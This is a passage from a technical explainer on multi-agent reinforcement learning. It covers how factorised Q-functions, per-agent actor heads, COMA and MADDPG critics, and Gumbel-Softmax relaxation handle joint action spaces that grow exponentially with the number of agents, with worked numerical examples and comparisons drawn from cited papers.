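Fu and colleagues conclude that algorithms of this kind "fundamentally fail to converge" on the game, but their proof shows only that the values cannot all be right at once. An additive network could give agent 1's actions the values 1 and 0, and agent 2's the values 0 and −1. The sums are correct for every joint action except (2, 2), which gets −1 instead of 1. The controller would choose (1, 1) and earn 1, as predicted. If it already chose (1, 1) most of the time, the error at (2, 2) would rarely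 affect training. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019) argue more generally in *Deep Coordination Graphs* that a sum of per-agent values can represent any deterministic joint policy, but that learning may not find a good one.

### Pairwise terms

A term that depends on both agents' actions can store all four payoffs of the matching game exactly. With two agents this is just a joint output layer, so it saves nothing. With more agents, a network can have a term for each pair and still be far smaller than one with an output for every joint action. A coordination graph specifies which pairs have a term, by representing agents as points and joining those whose actions affect each other's value. The Q-function is then

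Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = sum of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) over agents + sum of Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) over connected pairs.

Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of actions, so the pairwise terms need 1,125 outputs. With 200 hidden units, that means 225,000 weights in the last layer. Separate per-agent terms would add 50 outputs, but they aren't needed because the pairwise terms can include them. Böhmer and colleagues reduce the number of weights further by using the same network for every pair. The network takes a summary of the two agents' histories as input and has one output for each combination of their actions.

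Finding the maximum takes more work because the agents can no longer maximise their terms separately, as *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) points out, but it is still easy if the graph has no loops. Suppose ten agents form a chain, with a pairwise term between each agent and the next. For each of agent 2's five actions, the controller finds agent 1's best reply and the value of their combined terms. It uses those five values to do the same for agents 2 and 3, and continues along the chain. Each of the nine links has 25 combinations, so the controller checks 225 combinations instead of 9,765,625. It then traces the best replies back to get the exact best joint action.

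Flavin and Sen describe the computation needed to find the joint maximum as exponential without the individual-global-max condition and polynomial with it. The chain is a counterexample to the exponential claim, because it can represent the matching game, which violates the condition, yet finding its maximum takes little computation. The condition is enough to make the maximum tractable, but other structures can too.

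The same procedure, called message passing, can also be used on graphs with loops, but it may not converge, and its answer may not be the best. Böhmer and colleagues report that the computation it needs is proportional to km(n + m) times the number of connected pairs, where k is the number of rounds of messages. With ten agents, five actions and all 45 pairs connected, this comes to 3,375 per round, far below mⁿ.

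Finding the exact maximum can take much more computation. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Action-Graph Policies* that this computation grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far its connections are from a tree. The treewidth is 1 for a chain and n − 1 if every pair is connected. Exact maximisation can therefore take exponential time even when the network has only 1,125 outputs.

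Sums of pairwise terms can't represent a similar game to the matching game. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, each of at least three agents chooses 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if an even number of them choose 1, and 0 otherwise. With three agents, adding the payoffs of the joint actions with an even number of 1s and subtracting the others gives 4. (Gupta and colleagues get −2 because of a sign error, but any nonzero result supports their argument.) The same calculation gives 0 for any sum of pairwise terms. Each term ignores at least one agent, so switching that agent's action reverses the sign in front of the term without changing its value, and the two cancel. The best pairwise fit is again 0.5 for every joint action.

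A term for all three agents solves this problem, and larger terms can represent still more complicated dependencies. In the following table, ten agents have five actions each, the last hidden layer has 200 units, and the network has a term for every possible group of the given size:

| Agents in each term | Outputs | Weights in the last layer | Finding the exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10,000 | Each agent separately |
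| 2 | 1,125 | 225,000 | Exponential in the worst case |
| 3 | 15,000 | 3 million | Exponential in the worst case |
| 5 | 787,500 | 157.5 million | Exponential in the worst case |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1.95 billion | Compare all outputs |

The sum of per-agent values and the joint output layer are the two ends of this range. A designer who knows which agents affect one another can include only those groups of agents.

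### Earlier tests of these networks

*Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2021) tested how accurately such networks learn known payoff tables. The games last one step and have no state, so the networks receive a constant input and differ mainly in how they divide the output. Each network had 16 hidden units and trained on 100,000 randomly chosen joint actions. The joint design used one network for the whole team, and the other designs used one for each term.

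In the dispersion game, each agent chooses one of two actions, and the team earns more the more evenly it splits. In the six-agent Climb game, the team earns 6 if everyone chooses the first of three actions, 3 if nobody does, and 0 otherwise. The penalty game has two best joint actions, and mixing their components can cost the team 6. The table shows how many of the best joint actions each design identified, averaged over ten runs:

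| Game | Joint actions | Joint output layer | Sum of per-agent values | Terms for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion, 6 agents | 64 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dispersion, 12 agents | 4,096 | 210 of 924 | 186 of 924 | 924 of 924 |
| Climb, 6 agents | 729 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Penalty, 6 agents | 729 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The joint output layer did well on small games and badly on large ones. With 64 joint actions, each appeared about 1,560 times in training, but with 4,096, each appeared about 24 times. In a firefighting game with nine agents and 524,288 combinations of actions and private information, at least four fifths of the combinations never appeared. The joint network found 2,556 of the 17,682 best combinations, while the pairwise design found all of them. That game's reward is a sum of contributions from individual houses, which suits the pairwise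 design's small terms.

These failures come from too little training, since a joint output layer can represent any of the games. The comparison also favours networks that sum many terms, even though Castellini and colleagues gave all networks the same learning rate so that none could learn faster. In the 12-agent dispersion game, one update adjusts all 66 pairwise terms, so their sum can change much faster than a single output of the joint network.

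The other designs have errors that more training would not remove. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019), an earlier short version, also reports the error on the best joint action alone. In the Climb game, that joint action has a reward of 6. The errors imply that the pairwise design valued it at about 3.2, still enough to rank it first, and that the sum of per-agent values put it at about −1.2.

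Using a term for every group of three agents reduced the average error from 0.25 to 0.17, but gave the best joint action a negative value. The exact least-squares fit also gives it about −0.7, so poor training isn't the cause. The best joint action is only one of 729, so a fit can get its value badly wrong, and lead to a poor decision, while still having a low average error.

In another game, the Platonia dilemma, six agents earn 6 if exactly one of them sends a telegram. The team succeeds in 5 of the 32 joint actions where a given agent stays silent, but in only 1 of the 32 where it sends. The best pairwise fit gives a value of about 5.6 to nobody sending and 3.0 to exactly one agent sending, so the controller chooses a joint action that earns nothing. Among the designs whose terms cover fewer than all six agents, only some with terms for groups of five represented the game correctly.

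Castellini and colleagues used random joint actions in nearly all of these tests, whereas a DQN increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimated values. They repeated the six-agent dispersion game with a policy that favoured higher-valued joint actions, and the results were much the same. None of the tests showed how an inaccurate maximum affects later targets, which only happens in games with several steps. The later section on trained networks covers comparisons on such games.

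### What "must enumerate" means

A DQN with one output per joint action has mⁿ outputs for n agents with m actions each. The Q-learning loss requires only the Q-value of the joint action taken and the maximum Q-value in the next state, so a network that can produce these two values another way does not need an output for every joint action.

Finding the exact maximum without making any assumption about the Q-function requires either mⁿ network outputs or mⁿ runs of the network. QTRAN shows how hard it is to avoid this exponential growth without restricting the Q-function. It learns an unrestricted Q-function alongside a sum of per-agent values, and uses the sum to choose actions. Making the two agree exactly would require a constraint for every joint action, so QTRAN uses an approximate penalty instead. Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN performed poorly in complex environments.

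Restricting the form of the Q-function makes it possible to find its exact maximum without enumerating joint actions. Lin and colleagues mention VDN and QMIX as ways to do this. They describe both as sums of per-agent values, but only VDN is one. A VDN could have used the same joined observations as their actor-critic method, with only 5n outputs for n agents. With three agents, an ordinary DQN would also have been practical, because its joint output layer would have only 125 units.

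VDN trains with the DQN loss and has no actor, yet its output layer grows only linearly with the number of agents. The reduction from mⁿ outputs to mn therefore comes from giving each agent its own group of outputs, which an actor can also do.

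## How an actor outputs a joint action with one head per agent

### From robot joints to agents

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the algorithm behind Lin and colleagues' central controller, comes from robotics. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced it in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They started from the problem that the number of combined actions multiplies with each joint in a robot, much as it does with each agent in a team. If an arm has seven joints, and each motor can push one way, push the other way or do nothing, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combined actions, and a DQN needs an output for each. With eleven settings per motor, there would be more than 19 million.

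DDPG's actor has one output per joint instead. Each output is a number between −1 and 1 that sets the force on that joint, so seven outputs are enough however fine the control has to be. Lillicrap and colleagues used 300 units in the last hidden layer, so the output layer has 2,100 weights. A DQN with the same hidden layer would need 656,100 output weights if each joint had three settings.

They also objected that a learner would struggle to explore so many combinations, and that listing them all discards information about how the actions are structured. Both are good objections to an output layer that lists every combination, but not to DQNs in general. A Q-network with a separate group of three outputs for each joint, as in action branching, would need only 21 outputs, though it could not output an arbitrary force.

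An actor that controls a team produces outputs for each agent instead of each joint. A joint needs only one number, but each agent in cooperative navigation chooses from a list of m moves, so it needs a group of m numbers, called a head.

### One training step of a central controller

With ten agents and five actions each, the actor receives the joined observations, which are 400 numbers in Lin and colleagues' version of the task. It outputs 50 numbers in ten groups of five, one group per agent. After random noise is added, each agent takes the action with the largest number in its group. The critic receives the same 400 numbers and the joint action, written as 50 more, and outputs a single Q-value.

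Training repeats these steps, where μ(s) stands for the joint action that the actor chooses in state s:

1. The controller carries out the actor's joint action and stores the state, joint action, reward and next state in a memory called a replay buffer.
2. It draws a random batch of stored transitions.
3. For each one, it computes the target r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)). Q′ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the critic and the actor, called target networks.
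4. It adjusts the critic's weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to the target.
5. It adjusts the actor's weights to raise Q(s, μ(s)), the critic's estimate for the actor's own choice.
6. It moves the weights of both target networks a small fraction τ of the way towards the current ones.

DDPG differs from a DQN in the third step. In the earlier DQN example, the best next action was worth −5 and the target was −5.7. If the target actor picks an action that the target critic values at −5.3, the target is −1.2 + 0.9 × (−5.3) = −5.97. DDPG uses this action without searching for a better one. A batch of 32 transitions therefore takes 32 runs of the target actor and 32 of the target critic, whereas checking every joint action took 312.5 million runs.

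As with a DQN, the replay buffer can hold joint actions from a much older policy, because the target value uses the next action output by the target actor, not one stored in the buffer.

The fifth step uses the chain rule. The gradient for the actor's weights θ is the average over the batch of

∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇μ(s), evaluated at a = μ(s),

where the first gradient is with respect to the joint action and the second is with respect to θ. The first factor has 50 entries, one for each action input of the critic. An entry is positive if raising that input slightly would raise the critic's estimate. The second factor relates each of the actor's 50 outputs to its weights. So if the entry for "agent 3 goes left" is positive, the update pushes up the actor's output for that move. A single backward pass, through the critic and then the actor, covers all ten agents, and the critic's own weights stay fixed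 while it happens.

This works unchanged for a robot arm because a motor can push slightly harder, but an agent in cooperative navigation chooses from discrete moves and can't adjust one slightly. Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG* that the gradient with respect to the action does not exist when actions are discrete. Lin and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax approximation, which the next section explains.

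The last step keeps the targets from shifting too quickly. Lillicrap and colleagues set τ to 0.001, so a target network takes about 700 updates to move halfway to a fixed set of weights. They needed target copies of both the actor and the critic to train the critic reliably without divergence.

### The size of every layer

The table shows the number of weights in each network for ten agents, assuming both networks have two hidden layers of 200 units. It leaves out biases, which would add little to the totals.

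| | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 400 | 450 |
| Weights into the first hidden layer | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| Weights into the second hidden layer | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Weights into the output layer | 10,000 | 200 |
| Outputs | 50 | 1 |
| Total weights | 130,000 | 130,200 |

Counting target networks, the controller stores 520,400 weights, while a DQN with the same hidden layers would store about 3.9 billion.

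The first layer is now the largest in the actor. With twenty agents, it would have 320,000 weights, while the output layer would have only 20,000. For ten agents, using the 60-number full state as the input would cut the first layer from 80,000 weights to 12,000.

### A learned maximum

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the actor as a network that predicts the argmax of the Q-function. The prediction can be wrong because training only follows the critic's slope from the actor's current output, which may lead to a local maximum.

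The earlier game in which two agents earn 1 if both choose their first action, 0.5 if both choose their second and 0 otherwise shows how this happens. Let p and q be the weights that the actor puts on the first action for agents 1 and 2, and suppose that the critic interpolates smoothly between the four payoffs:

Q = pq + 0.5(1 − p)(1 − q).

The slope with respect to p is 1.5q − 0.5, which is positive only if q is above 1/3. Likewise, the slope with respect to q is 1.5p − 0.5, which is positive only if p is above 1/3. An actor that starts with both weights at 0.5 moves to the joint action worth 1. If it starts with both at 0.2, both slopes are −0.2, so it moves to the joint action worth 0.5 and stays there, although the critic is exactly right about all four joint actions in both cases.

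Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) study this problem for single robots in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*. In one of their tasks, balancing a pendulum, some ranges of force are off limits, so the critic's estimate has several separate peaks. An actor trained with TD3, a refined version of DDPG, settled on one of the lower peaks.

A larger actor does not remove local optima among actions, because the task's reward determines where the peaks lie. Large neural networks usually have many good solutions, so training tends to find one, and this is often given as a reason not to worry about local optima. Jain and colleagues argue that this reasoning applies to a network's weights but not to actions.

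Their remedy is to train several actors and take whichever proposed action the critic rates highest. The original actor's action is among the candidates, so the chosen action is never worse than it by the critic's estimate. Each additional actor trains on an altered critic in which every value below the best one found so far is raised to that level. This flattens the lower peaks, so the later actors cannot get stuck on them.

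Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025) remove the actor in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*. Their network outputs a limited number of candidate actions in each state and estimates a value for each. The Q-value of any other action is a weighted average of these estimates, with nearby candidates counting for more. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the best candidate has the highest Q-value of any action and can be found just by comparing the candidates. The method did about as well as TD3 on standard robot tasks and better on tasks that restricted the allowed actions, where local optima are common.

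These experiments all use a single learner, mostly with continuous actions, so they are only indirect evidence about teams. Lillicrap and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome can depend heavily on the run. On a task where a seven-joint arm must hit a ball to a target, DDPG averaged 0.30 over five runs, with a best score of 1.74, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the score of a planning algorithm that knows the physics. Different local optima could explain this spread, but so could luck in exploration.

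When a central controller reaches a poor local maximum, the agents carry out a worse joint action, and the critic's targets are too low because they use that action's value.

### Policies that output probabilities

A central controller can also learn a stochastic policy, which needs no gradient with respect to the action. The actor has the same 50 outputs, but a softmax turns each group of five into probabilities, and the controller samples each agent's action from that agent's group. The heads are independent given the input, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

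π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s).

Its logarithm is a sum with one term per head:

log π(a | s) = log π₁(a₁ | s) + … + log πₙ(aₙ | s).

If agent 1 goes left with probability 0.5 and agent 2 goes right with probability 0.2, the two moves occur together with probability 0.1. In this way, 50 numbers assign a probability to each of the 9,765,625 joint actions, and the controller never has to list them.

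Training multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by an estimate of the joint action's advantage, such as the signal r + γV(s′) − V(s) described earlier. Take the head from the earlier softmax example, with probabilities of 0.59, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.03. If the agent took the second action and the advantage is 2, the update pushes the five scores in proportion to

2 × (−0.59, 0.78, −0.08, −0.08, −0.03).

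The second action becomes more likely and the others less likely. The action only determines which probability goes up, so it doesn't matter that it can't be adjusted by a small amount.

Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, are an early source for this way of shrinking a central controller. They split the joint probability into a product over agents and write that this reduces the size of the action space from mⁿ to mn. The team still has mⁿ joint actions, but the network's output shrinks, as they correctly explain in the preceding sentence. They may not have been the first, because Balachandar, Dieter and Ramachandran (2019), in *Collaboration of AI Agents via Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the formula and credit the reduction to a 2016 work by Moradi.

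Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer apply the split to policy gradients, the family of methods that adjust action probabilities directly. They argue for the split without mentioning a critic's gradient or Gumbel-Softmax. They also say that exponential growth in the observation space still makes central controllers impractical for complex tasks. This claim has the same problem as Lin and colleagues' "exploding input nodes": the network's input grows only in proportion to the number of agents. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tasks, 16 agents each receive 212 numbers, which join into a list of only 3,392.

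Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method, uses the same heads but limits how far one update can move the policy. For each stored action, it computes the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to that under the old one. Once the ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction the advantage favours, the action stops contributing to the gradient.

With several heads, the designer has to decide whether to compute the ratio from the probability of the joint action or from each agent's own probability. The joint ratio is the product of the agents' ratios, so if each of ten agents becomes 5% more likely to repeat its action, the joint ratio is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63. With ε = 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2, which the joint ratio reaches when each agent becomes, on average, only about 1.8% more likely to repeat its action. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a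 separate ratio for each agent. Each agent's probability can then rise by 20% before the limit applies, but ten such increases multiply the probability of the joint action by about 6.2.

The heads can share hidden layers or each have their own. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, describes both versions for controllers that plan repairs. One uses a single network for all agents' action probabilities, and the other gives each agent a separate network that receives the joint history. For ten agents and the layer sizes above, both versions have 50 outputs in total, but the shared version has 130,000 weights and the separate version has 1.21 million.

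### Separate actors in MADDPG

In Lowe and colleagues' algorithm, multi-agent DDPG (MADDPG), each actor receives only its own agent's observation. Ten agents have ten actors with five outputs each, so the total is again 50, but no single network outputs a joint action.

The target for agent i's centralised critic is

rᵢ + γQᵢ′(s′, μ₁′(o₁′), …, μₙ′(oₙ′)),

where oⱼ′ is what agent j observes at the next step. Computing it requires the target actors of all the agents, which is easy in a simulation. Lowe and colleagues gave every agent its own critic so that agents could have different or even conflicting rewards. If the team shares one reward, a single critic is enough, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes. It adds that MADDPG itself is no longer widely used, although centralised critics are.

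MADDPG is large because it has a separate critic for each agent, and each critic needs the joined observations of the whole team. Lin and colleagues gave MADDPG's networks 128 units per hidden layer, and their central controller 225 units with three agents and 240 with six. These sizes give both methods about 124,000 weights for three agents, not including target networks. For six agents, the central controller has about 199,000 weights and MADDPG about 353,000.

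The two methods also update actors differently. In centralised DDPG, the critic evaluates the joint action the actor would choose now, so all ten agents' actions are current. When MADDPG updates agent 1's actor, it uses agent 1's current choice but takes the other agents' actions from the replay buffer. Agent 1 therefore learns to respond well to what its teammates did when the transition was stored. If they have since changed their behaviour, that response may be out of date.

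### COMA's critic

A policy gradient with a shared advantage gives every agent the same signal. If nine agents move sensibly and the tenth causes a collision, the advantage may be negative, and all ten become less likely to repeat their actions. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (COMA; Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by comparing each agent's action with what that agent could have done instead.

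The comparison requires Q-values for one agent's alternative actions while the other agents' actions stay the same. An ordinary Q-network would need mⁿ outputs to provide them, and Foerster and colleagues call such a network impractical to train. Their critic instead takes the other agents' actions as input and has m outputs, one for each action of the remaining agent. With ten agents and five actions each, the critic uses 45 inputs for the other nine agents' actions and has five outputs.

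The advantage for agent i is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(s, a with aᵢ replaced by b),

where the sum runs over agent i's actions b, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that its actor gives to b. Suppose that the five outputs are −5, −6, −7, −6 and −8, and the agent chooses these actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is −5.8. If the agent took the first action, its advantage is 0.8, and if it took the second, −0.2. Its teammates' mistakes affect all five values, so they largely cancel out of the difference.

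The whole team shares one critic. In a version for a simulated football game, Balachandar and colleagues include a one-hot code in the critic's input to identify the player it is evaluating. Their critic has 11 output units, instead of the 1,331 that a joint output layer would need for a team of three players with 11 actions each.

For ten agents, ten runs of the critic give 50 values, which cover the joint action the team took and the 40 others that differ from it in one agent's action. These values are enough to compute the advantage, but not to find the maximum for a DQN target. Taking the critic's largest output for one agent after another would only be the coordinate ascent described earlier.

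MADDPG's critic could produce the same five values in five runs, so COMA's design mainly saves computation. A later section covers the separate problem of whether either critic can learn accurate values for so many joint actions.

### The saving comes from the split

None of these designs needs an output for every joint action, and all of them have an actor. It is tempting to conclude that the actor is responsible. But an actor can just as well have one softmax over all joint actions, and then its output layer is as large as a DQN's. For ten agents with five actions each, the four possibilities are:

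| | Joint output layer | Per-agent heads |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based | DQN: 9,765,625 outputs | VDN with joined observations: 50 outputs |
| Actor-critic | Actor with one softmax over joint actions: 9,765,625 outputs | Centralised DDPG, or a stochastic policy with independent heads: 50 outputs |

Replacing the DQN with an actor-critic method while keeping the joint output layer does not reduce the number of weights, and it adds a critic. Splitting the output by agent reduces its size by a factor of almost 200,000 in either row. The smallest design in the table is the VDN, which is value-based. With the layer sizes above, it has 130,000 weights, while centralised DDPG has 260,200 because it also needs a critic.

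Bhustali and colleagues trained methods from all four cells. Their largest system has four components, each with three actions (do nothing, repair or inspect), so a joint output layer has 81 units and per-agent heads have 12 in total. They describe the multi-agent split as "orthogonal" to the choice between value-based and actor-critic methods. Lin and colleagues covered three of the cells on their three-agent task by training DDPG, a centralised VDN and a DQN with one output per joint action.

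A joint softmax is harder to train than its size alone suggests. A DQN update directly changes the output for one joint action, but a softmax has to sum the exponentials of all 9,765,625 scores to compute any probability, and each update adjusts every score. However, unlike independent heads, a joint softmax can represent any probability distribution over joint actions, including ones in which the agents' choices depend on each other.

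An actor is still useful because it can output continuous forces or random actions, and it can work from different information than the critic. Lowe and colleagues chose an actor-critic method for the last reason. They wanted centralised training with decentralised execution, and a Q-function generally has to receive the same information during training and execution. VDN avoids this problem because each of its terms depends on only one agent's history. A central controller has every agent's observations in both phases, so it does not need an actor for this purpose.

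## How Gumbel-Softmax lets gradients pass through discrete actions

### Why the gradient stops at a discrete choice

DDPG's actor update needs a gradient with respect to the action, which does not exist for discrete actions. If a head gives three actions scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent takes the action with the largest score, the one-hot code for that action is (1, 0, 0). Raising the second score by any amount less than 1 leaves the code unchanged. The derivative of the code with respect to the scores is therefore zero, except at a tie, where the code jumps and has no derivative. The chain rule multiplies the critic's slope by this derivative, so the actor's update is zero.

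The critic also presents a problem, because the Q-function is defined only for the three actions and not for a mixture such as (0.6, 0.4, 0). It therefore has no slope with respect to the action, which is the missing gradient that Tilbury and colleagues describe. A critic network always has a slope because it accepts any list of numbers, but if it has trained only on one-hot actions, no data directly determine that slope.

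The policy gradients described earlier avoid both problems because they never differentiate with respect to the action. DDPG and MADDPG do, so they need a differentiable substitute for the discrete choice of action.

### Choosing an action by adding noise

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced such a substitute for networks that make random discrete choices. Maddison and colleagues found the same method independently. It starts from an older way of sampling, the Gumbel-max trick:

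1. For each action, draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Turn it into Gumbel noise, g = −log(−log u).
3. Add the noise to the action's score.
4. Take the action with the largest total.

Random numbers of about 0.40, 0.76 and 0.29 give noise of 0.1, 1.3 and −0.2. Adding this noise to scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives totals of 2.1, 2.3 and −0.2, so the agent takes the second action.

The agent takes each action with exactly its softmax probability, which is 0.67, 0.24 or 0.09 here. This is because −log u has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of 1. Dividing it by the exponential of the action's score gives a waiting time with that exponential as its rate, and the action with the largest total has the shortest wait. Among several independent events, each comes first with a probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which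 is the softmax formula.

The trick separates the randomness from the scores. Once the noise is fixed, each total is a score plus a constant, which is easy to differentiate. Only the step that picks the largest total still blocks gradients.

### Replacing the largest total with a softmax

Gumbel-Softmax replaces that step with a softmax that has a temperature, τ:

yᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

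where ℓᵢ is the score of action i and gᵢ is its noise. The result is a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. For the totals above, it depends on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | Relaxed output |
|---|---|
| 10 | (0.36, 0.36, 0.28) |
| 1 | (0.43, 0.53, 0.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.12, 0.88, 0.00) |

As τ approaches 0, the list approaches the one-hot code (0, 1, 0). At any temperature above 0, a small change in a score changes the list smoothly, so the chain rule works again. If the critic's slopes for the three action inputs are d₁, d₂ and d₃, the gradient for score i is

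yᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)/τ,

where d̄ is the average of the slopes weighted by y. With slopes of 1, −0.5 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the three gradients are about 0.36, −0.35 and −0.01. The update therefore raises the first score and lowers the second.

### A hard choice forward and a soft gradient backward

An agent can't go 43% left and 53% right, so the relaxed list is not an action that it can carry out. Jang and colleagues therefore also propose a straight-through version for problems that need a real choice, and name reinforcement learning as an example. The forward pass uses the one-hot code (0, 1, 0), and the backward pass uses the derivative of the relaxed list (0.43, 0.53, 0.04) in its place. For one head, an actor update works like this:

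1. The actor outputs the scores, and the program adds noise and picks the largest total.
2. The critic receives the one-hot code of that action and returns a Q-value.
3. The backward pass computes the critic's slopes at that one-hot code.
4. It multiplies them by the derivative of the relaxed list and continues into the actor's weights.

Tilbury and colleagues describe MADDPG as using this version. They infer from the released code that the temperature was left at 1 in both Lowe and colleagues' work and a later benchmark.

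### Bias and unstable gradients

Training needs gradient estimates that are correct on average and don't vary too much between samples. A high temperature reduces the variation but adds bias, because the relaxed sample becomes nearly uniform whatever the action scores are.

A low temperature makes the list closer to a real choice, but it also makes the gradient vary widely between draws. With the same slopes and noise as before, lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the gradient for the first score from 0.36 to 1.57. If the first action's noise were −0.7 instead of 0.1, the same change would lower that gradient from 0.28 to 0.0007. At low temperatures, most draws contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the few in which actions nearly tie contribute a lot.

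Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero, though a fixed temperature of 1 was good enough in one of their two main tests.

Sources disagree about whether a low temperature removes the bias of the straight-through version. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) states that lowering the temperature gives low bias and high variance. In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), the average estimate at τ = 0.1 came close to the exact gradient in a simulation. But *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives a proof that part of the bias can remain however low the temperature is.

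When a head has two actions, A and B, and the temperature is very low, nearly all of the gradient comes from near-ties, in which each action wins about half the time. The average gradient then depends on the average of the critic's slopes at A and B. The correct gradient depends on the difference between the critic's values for A and B. The two gradients are equal if the critic's estimate follows a straight line or a parabola between the actions, but they can differ for other shapes.

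Suppose the critic correctly gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 1, but its slope in the direction from A to B is −1 at both ends. Between them, its estimate dips just below 0, climbs to just above 1 and then falls back to 1. The average of the slopes at the two ends is −1, so training makes B, the better action, less likely. This is an extreme case, but one-hot training data cannot rule it out because they contain no actions between A and B.

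The fully relaxed version, which also gives the critic the soft list in the forward pass, doesn't have this problem at low temperatures. Its near-ties are spread along the whole line between A and B, and the critic's slopes along that line average out to the difference between its values at A and B. In Jang and colleagues' experiments with images of handwritten digits, the fully relaxed version had a lower error than the straight-through version on all four tests. When the network learned to generate digits using choices among ten options, for example, the error was 101.5 for the fully relaxed version and 107.8 for the straight-through version.

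Another remedy is to train the critic on soft actions. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) gives the critic each agent's action probabilities, although each agent carries out a single action. In a simulated battle, the only task in this comparison, the method never succeeded during training when its critic received one-hot actions instead. The proposed explanation is that soft actions give exact gradients through the critic, and that the critic is especially important early in training.

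### Temperature and exploration

Tilbury and colleagues write that the temperature also controls exploration, because a more relaxed distribution gives more weight to other actions. This is true if the agent samples its action from the relaxed list. With the totals above, that agent would take the second action with probability 0.53 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at 0.1.

In the straight-through version, the temperature cannot change the hard choice of action. Dividing the totals 2.1, 2.3 and −0.2 by a temperature of 0.1 gives 21, 23 and −2, and the second is still the largest.

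Exploration then depends on how large the noise is compared with the gaps between scores. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent takes a lower-scoring action about a third of the time, whatever the temperature. If training changes the scores to 20, 10 and 0, this happens about once in 22,000 draws. The temperature affects exploration indirectly, by changing the gradients and therefore how quickly the gaps grow. A designer who wants more exploration can divide the scores by a separate number before adding the noise. Dividing scores of 2, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the probability of the top-scoring action from 0.67 to 0.51.

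### One relaxed choice per agent

Gumbel-Softmax makes a discrete choice differentiable, but it does not make the output layer smaller. A relaxed choice among k options needs k scores, k noise values and k outputs. For ten agents with five actions each, a single relaxed choice among all joint actions would need 9,765,625 of each. A critic that received this choice directly would need the same number of action inputs, so its first layer would also grow exponentially with the number of agents.

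With per-agent heads, the program instead draws five noise values for each head, applies the softmax within that head, and joins the ten results into a list of 50 numbers for the critic. Because each head has its own noise, the agents' choices are independent given the input.

Jang and colleagues split their networks in the same way, although their work doesn't involve agents. One of their hidden layers represents 20 choices among ten options each, using 200 units to cover 10²⁰ possible combinations.

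*G2MAF* (2026) applies a softmax to each agent separately, without Gumbel noise, to improve the actions of an already trained team in StarCraft battles. It gives illegal actions a probability of zero in each head, computes the critic's gradient through the softmax, and moves the scores in that direction, with one limit on the total distance across all agents. Each agent then takes its highest-scoring legal action, so a small step often leaves the actions unchanged. For example, an agent with scores of 2, 1 and 0 switches to its second action only if the step closes the gap of 1 between the top two scores.

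### Poor results in grid worlds

Doubts about Gumbel-Softmax in multi-agent learning come mainly from a comparison of nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks by Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. MADDPG was competitive only in some of the particle tasks, the group that includes cooperative navigation. It did especially badly in two grid worlds:

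- In level-based foraging, agents collect food from a grid. Each agent and each item has a level, and a group can collect an item only if the agents' levels add up to at least the item's level.
- In the multi-robot warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves, deliver them and return them. Each robot observes only a 3 × 3 area, and the team earns a reward only when it completes a delivery.

On a 10 × 10 foraging grid with three agents, MADDPG collected 0.24 of the available reward, while VDN and QMIX each collected 0.84. In the warehouse with four robots, MADDPG scored 0.54 and MAPPO scored 49.42. Papoudakis and colleagues attributed MADDPG's poor results to the bias of Gumbel-Softmax.

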